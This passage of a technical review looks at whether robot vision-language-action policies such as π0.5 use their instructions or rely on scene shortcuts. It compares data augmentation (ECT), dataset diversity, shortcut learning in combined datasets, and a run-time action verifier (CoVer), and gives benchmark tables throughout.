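| New task: ECT data and loss | 22.1% | 31.3% | 35.7% | 22.5% | 27.9% |

ECT raised average success with swapped objects from 36% to 59%. The data account for about 20 of the 23 points gained, and the loss for the other three. The largest gain from the loss, five points on Long, is no bigger than the usual variation between training runs there. Success on the original tasks stayed above 92%.

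The gain does not come from training on the test scenes. Chen and colleagues compared each swapped test scene with the mirrored and shifted demonstrations, and even in the closest match, objects were an average of 6.4 cm from their test positions. The advantage remained after reinforcement learning on the original tasks, when success with swapped objects averaged 55% with ECT and 34% without it.

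Testing the loss on CALVIN required no new data. The benchmark's three training environments have the drawer, slider, switch and button in different places, so some demonstrations already pair the same instruction with different movements. After training, the policies had to complete chains of five tasks in a fourth environment.

| Training | Completed all five tasks | Average number completed in a row |
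|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.6% | 3.63 |
| Original data, ECT loss | 75.6% | 4.28 |
| ECT data, ordinary loss | 65.7% | 3.98 |
| ECT data and loss | 70.6% | 4.21 |

Here the loss alone added 18 points, much more than on LIBERO. With 1,000 test sequences per policy, chance in the trials does not explain the difference, but each policy comes from only one training run. The versions with added data also trained on each demonstration fewer times, because they had more examples but the same training time. So the table doesn't show that constructed data are worse than natural pairs.

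Chen and colleagues collected the alternative demonstrations for a real UR5e arm by hand. Four objects and a box stood on a table, and the instruction named the object to put in the box. They trained each policy on 400 demonstrations, with 100 per object in one layout for the standard policy and 25 per object in each of four layouts for the ECT policies.

| Test | Standard | ECT data | ECT data and loss |
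|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| New positions | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| New positions and a white coffee can | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Two cans swapped | 4 of 20 | 12 of 14 | 20 of 20 |

No training layout included the new positions. For the swap test, Chen and colleagues trained separate ECT policies without the layout that matched the swapped arrangement. Success in new positions rose from 3 to 35 of 40 trials. The data account for 27 of the 32 extra successes, and the five-trial gain from the loss could be due to chance.

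This is strong evidence that the policy located the named object, because the instruction determined which of several objects to take and a remembered position would usually have been wrong. The result covers only familiar object names and one kind of task.

### New targets

Swapping objects does not test whether a policy will follow a request for something else in a familiar scene. ECT's additional demonstrations prepare a policy more directly for moved objects than for new requests. For example, suppose a cup and a bowl are on a table, and the policy can only reach left or right. The cup is on the left in the original layout and on the right in the mirrored one.

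| Demonstrations | Is the image enough to choose? | Is the instruction enough to choose? |
|---|---|---|
| "Take the cup" in both layouts | Yes | No |
| "Take the cup" and "take the bowl" in the original layout | No | Yes |
| Both instructions in both layouts | No | No |

In the first row, a vision-only policy can learn to reach left in one layout and right in the other. In the second, a policy only needs to remember one motion for each instruction. Only the third row requires the policy to combine the instruction with the image. The UR5e experiment had demonstrations of this kind, with four objects in four layouts. Adding ECT data to the Goal suite also provides them, because its tasks already share a scene. In most other LIBERO scenes, the mirrored version still has only one task, so a policy can continue to rely on vision alone.

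The results on new tasks partly fit this account. With the language model frozen, ECT added 15 points on Goal, eight on Object, three on Long and nothing on Spatial. All of the average gain came from the data. Adding the loss lowered the average slightly, from 29.7% to 27.9%, which could be due to chance. But when Chen and colleagues trained all the weights, ECT beat the official π0.5 by 17 points on Object and only five on Goal. They did not train the official version themselves, so it is not a matched control.

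Freezing the language model may also limit how well the policy carries out new instructions. On Spatial, the official π0.5 completed 53.0% of the new tasks, and a version trained with ECT on all weights completed 53.2%. When the language model was frozen, the policy completed about 22%, with or without ECT.

The improvement is clearer in the labelled rollouts. When Chen and colleagues repeated the 381 cases with ECT, the share that did what the change required rose from 27% to 48%, while familiar behaviour fell from 69% to 47%. Without the Object cases, which changed only the scene, the share that did what the new instruction required rose from 23% to 41%. This comparison again uses the official π0.5, so some of the difference may come from the training method.

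The improvement depended on which part of the instruction changed. When Spatial instructions named a new destination, π0.5 completed the old placement in 29 of 30 rollouts before ECT and in 3 of 30 after it. When they named a new object, both versions still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial training instruction names the same black bowl, so the policy can fit the data without using the object's name, even when the scenes are mirrored.

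CounterAlign, which trains with mismatched instructions, has a different pattern of gains on LIBERO-PRO. The table shows average success over the four suites before and after each method.

| Method | Objects swapped | New task |
|---|---|---|
| ECT, language model frozen | 36% → 59% | 21% → 28% |
| ECT, all weights trained | 27% → 44% | 26% → 34% |
| CounterAlign | 27% → 41% | 25% → 41% |

The starting policies and training methods differ, so the table doesn't support a precise ranking. But ECT gained more than CounterAlign when objects moved, and CounterAlign gained at least as much as ECT when the instruction asked for a new task. Each did relatively well on the kind of change its training examples emphasise.

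A method can also improve on one test while getting worse on the other. In Zhang and colleagues' trials, APT chose the right object more often than π0.5 when the instruction changed (50.1% vs. 44.6%) but less often when the object moved (54.9% vs. 62.6%). New instructions therefore need their own test, even when a method improves success with moved objects. Even with the best method in the table, the policy fails more than half the time on new tasks.

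## Whether larger and more varied robot data removes the need

Most of the methods so far compensate for datasets in which the scene reveals the task. A larger dataset might not have that weakness, and a policy could then learn to use its instruction through ordinary imitation learning. This depends on whether the dataset grows by adding more demonstrations, more scenes or more tasks per scene.

### Demonstrations, scenes and tasks per scene

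Suppose every kitchen in a dataset contains a mug, a bowl, a plate and a spoon, arranged differently in each kitchen, and each instruction asks the robot to pick up one of them. The table gives the uncertainty about the instruction at the start of an episode for a policy that uses the whole image and for one that detects which objects are present but can't tell the kitchens apart.

| Dataset | Demonstrations | Uncertainty given the whole image | Uncertainty given only the list of objects |
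|---|---|---|---|
| One kitchen, one task | 100 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One kitchen, one task | 10,000 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 100 kitchens, one task in each (25 per object) | 10,000 | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| One kitchen, four tasks | 10,000 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 100 kitchens, four tasks in each | 10,000 | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Collecting 100 times as many demonstrations of one task leaves the instruction just as redundant. Collecting demonstrations in 100 kitchens, with one task in each, has a less certain effect. A policy can still ignore its instruction by memorizing which task goes with each kitchen, but this is harder than memorizing one kitchen and doesn't help in a new one. If the network represents objects more readily than whole kitchens, it needs the instruction to determine the task.

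Adding tasks to each scene raises the training loss of a policy that ignores its instruction, whatever features it learns. With a single kitchen, though, the policy can keep the loss low by memorizing one motion for each instruction, because the objects stay in place. The last dataset rules out both strategies because the policy needs the instruction to choose an object and the image to find it.

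### The case for varied data

Some of the best evidence that varied data helps comes from Physical Intelligence, the company that developed the π0.5 model. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in about 100 homes, along with much more data from other sources, including other robots and captioned images from the web. These other sources supplied 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase.

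They then tested the effect of variety by training versions of the policy on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. Every version saw the same number of distinct examples, so the versions differed in the variety of their data but not the amount. In two kitchens absent from training, the researchers instructed the robot to move one of five objects. They placed the named object farther away than the others, and estimate that a policy unable to interpret the instruction would choose correctly about 20% of the time.

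With more training locations, the robot chose the named object more often and completed the task more often. Both rates also rose, but more slowly, for kinds of object absent from the robot data, such as a funnel and safety goggles. This test comes close to measuring goal binding because the kitchens were new, so the robot couldn't rely on remembered places.

Web data mattered most for unfamiliar objects. Without it, the policy followed instructions about them significantly less often, but its performance on ordinary household tasks did not change significantly. Black and colleagues suggest that web data give the model broad knowledge of objects that the robot recordings lack. Leaving out recordings from other robots made the policy worse with both familiar and unfamiliar objects.

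The household recordings probably also contain many tasks per scene. People divided long recordings into steps and gave each step a label, such as "pick up the plate". When four dishes are beside a sink, the image alone leaves up to 2 bits of uncertainty about which dish the next label names. A policy that ignored the labels would often predict the wrong movement.

These are the developers' own results, and they don't isolate the number of scenes, because each new home also brought new objects. The training method matters too. Black and colleagues compared π0.5 with two versions of π0 trained on the same recordings from various robots. π0.5 followed instructions much more often than the original π0, but only slightly more often than the other version, which had also learned to predict actions as discrete tokens, as π0.5 does during pretraining. That version had no web data and no training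 in predicting the next step. Much of π0.5's advantage over the original π0 in following instructions therefore seems to come from how it learned to represent actions.

### More demonstrations of the same tasks

Chen and colleagues, who developed ECT, tested the effect of adding demonstrations without adding variety. They froze π0.5's language model and trained the policy for 30,000 steps each on 25%, 50% and 100% of the original LIBERO demonstrations. The table shows average success over the four suites.

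| Share of demonstrations | Original tasks | Objects swapped | New task, same scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94.5% | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 94.6% | 37.3% | 27.0% |
| 100% | 94.0% | 33.7% | 18.1% |

In every suite and with every amount of data, success after either change stayed at least 34 points below success on the original tasks. The higher figure for new tasks with 50% of the data could be due to chance, because there was only one training run for each amount. In the ECT experiments, success on the new Spatial tasks ranged from 16% to 29% across repeated runs of a single method.

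The researchers took the same share of demonstrations from every task, so even the smallest dataset covered every task and scene. The larger datasets only added more demonstrations of those tasks and scenes, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of adding new ones. The sweep also covers only a fourfold range of dataset sizes, and because the number of training steps was fixed, each demonstration received less training as the dataset grew.

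On the real UR5e arm, varying the object layout helped much more than adding demonstrations in a single layout. With the objects in new positions, the policy trained on 100 demonstrations in one layout succeeded in 1 of 50 trials. Increasing the demonstrations to 400 in one layout raised this to 3, while spreading the 400 over four layouts raised it to 38, even without the ECT loss.

Chen and colleagues also trained GR00T N1.7 on ECT data from all four LIBERO suites together instead of one suite at a time. Average success rose from 10.9% to 19.7% with swapped objects and from 20.9% to 24.5% on new tasks. But the joint model processed about 13 times as many training examples, so the gains may not come from the added variety.

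### When a large dataset is many small ones

Robot datasets often grow by combining collections from different laboratories. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, argue that this can create new shortcuts. They studied Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a public dataset of more than a million recordings that includes BridgeData V2 and Fractal. Each collection covers a narrow range of tasks and settings, and the collections look different from one another. A policy can therefore recognise the collection from the camera angle or the background and infer which tasks are likely.

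In their first example, three policies trained on OXE were told in SimplerEnv to put a spoon on a towel, a task from BridgeData V2. All three picked up a Coke can instead, a task found only in Fractal. Training on both datasets had not taught them to use the instruction to choose between the two tasks.

To measure diversity, Xing and colleagues turned the first image of each recording into a feature vector of length 1 and calculated

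S = 1 / E[ exp(−t · ‖x − y‖²) ],

where x and y are the vectors of two recordings drawn at random from the same collection, and t controls how close two images must be to count as similar. All 27 collections they examined scored far below common image datasets. Even DROID, which its creators designed to be diverse, scored lower by several orders of magnitude. The size of this gap depends heavily on t, however. At the setting they used, t = 20, doubling the squared distance between every pair of images from 0.5 to 1 would multiply the score by about 22,000.

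They then calculated how well an irrelevant factor c, such as the camera viewpoint, predicts the task k in a dataset made of two equally large collections. They assumed that the collections share no tasks or viewpoints, and that the two factors are independent within each collection. In that case,

2 · I(k; c) / ( H(k) + H(c) ) = 4 / (D + 4),

where D adds up the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within each collection. The left side is 1 when the viewpoint and the task determine each other, and 0 when they are unrelated. The last column below adds the uncertainty about the task that remains once the viewpoint is known.

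| Tasks per collection | Viewpoints per collection | Xing and colleagues' measure | Uncertainty about the task given the viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 bits |
| 4 | 4 | 0.33 | 2 bits |

Their measure counts both kinds of diversity the same way, but only adding tasks to a collection lets the instruction provide information that the viewpoint doesn't already provide. The viewpoint always reveals which collection a recording belongs to, so I(k; c) stays at 1 bit in all four rows. If each collection has one task, that bit is enough to identify the task, however many viewpoints there are.

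Xing and colleagues used tasks from LIBERO's Spatial suite, pairing one set of object positions with one range of viewpoints and a second set with another during training. They swapped the pairings for the test. Two VLAs, π0 and the smaller MiniVLA, and a policy without language input all relied on the viewpoint to choose their actions when each range was narrow. Widening the ranges reduced this reliance, perhaps because a wide range is harder to memorize, and so did moving them closer together. Adding object positions and instructions helped both VLAs but not the policy without language input.

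Adding viewpoints can also hurt performance. When the researchers increased the number from two to ten by giving each task its own viewpoint, MiniVLA's success on the swapped pairings fell to zero. With one viewpoint per task, the viewpoint is enough to identify the task, whereas it leaves 2.3 bits of uncertainty when ten tasks are split equally between two viewpoints.

An experiment on a real arm suggests that little overlap may be needed. The researchers fine-tuned π0 on two objects, each recorded with a different camera, and then asked for each object from the other camera's viewpoint. They scored how strongly the policy relied on the viewpoint, with 0 meaning no sign of this shortcut.

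| Training data | Shortcut score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 20% |
| A third object added, recorded from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| Artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

If the third object made up half the recordings from each camera, knowing the viewpoint would leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the task instead of none. The policy usually picked up the original objects correctly from the opposite viewpoint, even though the added recordings never showed them from that viewpoint. Collecting every combination of task and scene may therefore be unnecessary, which supports the case for larger datasets as long as new collections share some tasks with old ones.

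π0.5's developers report using OXE in pretraining, although Xing and colleagues cite π0.5 as a policy that largely avoids it. The developers combined OXE with their own laboratory recordings, and the policy became worse at following instructions when they left out both. This is evidence that laboratory collections can be useful as part of a broader mixture, but it doesn't show that OXE itself helped.

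Lian and colleagues trained a vision-only policy on BridgeData V2 and Fractal, and it almost never succeeded in SimplerEnv. Their results fit both sides of the argument. They suggest that lighting and backgrounds may have revealed the task during training. Those cues would be useless in SimplerEnv's different-looking scenes, just as memorizing 100 kitchens is useless in a new one. But the same kind of model with instructions succeeded more than half the time, so these varied data also created an incentive to use the instructions. The gap between the training losses (0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them) doesn't measure the strength of that incentive, because it is a difference in squared error and can't be converted into bits.

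### Fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained policy on a few tasks before using it. If each fine-tuning scene has only one task, the policy can minimize the new training loss without using its instruction, whatever the pretraining data contained.

Pretraining on large robot datasets did not stop the π0 policies from learning to follow the camera viewpoint. π0.5 was also pretrained, but after fine-tuning on LIBERO it usually failed to touch the named object on LIBERO-CF. Neither experiment tested the same policy in the same scenes before fine-tuning, so they don't show that fine-tuning removed an ability the policy once had.

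Lian and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning causes catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier abilities. If the policy mainly forgot what words mean, freezing its language model should help it follow new instructions. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, a π0.5 with a frozen language model did slightly worse on LIBERO-PRO's new tasks than the official version, which had all its weights trained. The two versions differ in other ways, but the result gives no sign that freezing the language model solves the problem. The classifier results in *Encoded but Not in Control* also suggest that the problem may be less that the policy forgets what words mean than how it uses its language features to choose an action.

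Fine-tuning can also use varied data. Black and colleagues specialised π0.5 for household work in a second training phase, but they kept web data and recordings from many homes in the mixture. If half the examples in such a mixture come from varied scenes with 2 bits of uncertainty about the instruction, and half come from single-task scenes with none, the average is 1 bit. Training on it therefore still favours using language in general, but the policy could recognise the single-task scenes and ignore its instruction there.

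Demonstrations of other tasks in those same scenes address this directly. In Fang and colleagues' real-robot tests, just two demonstrations of each less familiar task greatly raised success, even without guidance. CAST and ECT add similar variety artificially, so a dataset that already had several tasks per scene and several layouts per task would make much of what they add unnecessary. It is still unclear whether current pretraining provides enough of this variety. Chen and colleagues tested policies only after task-specific fine-tuning, and they list using policies without that fine-tuning as an open question.

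### Training a verifier instead of the policy

A developer could also use additional computing power to check a policy's actions at run time. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with further policy training on the same data, BridgeData V2 with 16 paraphrases of each instruction. One approach trained π0 on the paraphrases. The other kept the original π0 and used the paraphrases to train CoVer, a verifier that scores how well an action fits the image and instruction.

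CoVer turns the image and instruction into one vector and the action chunk, together with the robot's recent movements, into another. It trains with a contrastive loss of the same form as HULC's. At run time, the system works as follows:

1. Before the robot moves, a vision-language model looks at the scene and writes eight versions of the instruction.
2. π0 proposes five action chunks for each version, 40 in all.
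3. CoVer scores every chunk against the user's original instruction.
4. The system selects the version with the highest average score and executes its best chunk. It then repeats the process from the second step with a new image.

The SimplerEnv tests used deliberately difficult instruction wordings on four tasks like those in the training data and three with unfamiliar objects and distractors. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations and includes the verifier's compute for systems that use one.

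| System | Training compute | Familiar tasks | Tasks with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.34 × 10²⁰ | 41.5% | 29.7% |
| π0 trained on paraphrases | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 44.0% | 48.7% |
| π0 with CoVer | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| π0 trained on paraphrases, with CoVer | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | 65.5% | 62.0% |

Adding the verifier to the original policy beat training the policy on paraphrases by 13.0 points on the familiar tasks and 12.3 on the other tasks, with less than a third of the training compute. The gains of 22 and 13 points in the paper's abstract match the last row, so they include paraphrase training as well. Giving π0 one random paraphrase without verification left its averages almost unchanged, so the verifier's selection seems to matter.

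The compute figures leave out the computation needed to run the system. In a timing test, π0.5 took 56 milliseconds to propose one action chunk and 445 milliseconds to propose 16. CoVer's scoring added only about 8 milliseconds.

The tasks with distractors require the robot to choose an object. In one, it has to take a blue Red Bull can when a red Coca-Cola can is also present. Success was 6% for π0, 29% after paraphrase training and 51% with the verifier. But with a zucchini beside a carrot, the verifier did no better than paraphrase training (41% versus 42%). Kwok and colleagues report success rates but not which object the robot reached for, and each scene had only one task, so the results don't show whether the system would follow a different request in the same scene.

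The comparison is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, because "scaling policy learning" here means adding paraphrased instructions to the same images and actions. It doesn't test whether verification is better than collecting new scenes or more tasks per scene.

The verifier can only choose among actions that the policy proposes, and it learns from the same recordings as the policy. When Kwok and colleagues tested it on recorded and randomly chosen actions, it accepted 78.0% of the recorded actions, and 76.5% of the actions it accepted were recorded ones. The verifier can often easily reject a randomly chosen action without relying much on the instruction. If every recording of a scene shows the same task, the verifier could learn to approve that task whatever the user asks, so it needs varied data for the same reason the policy does.
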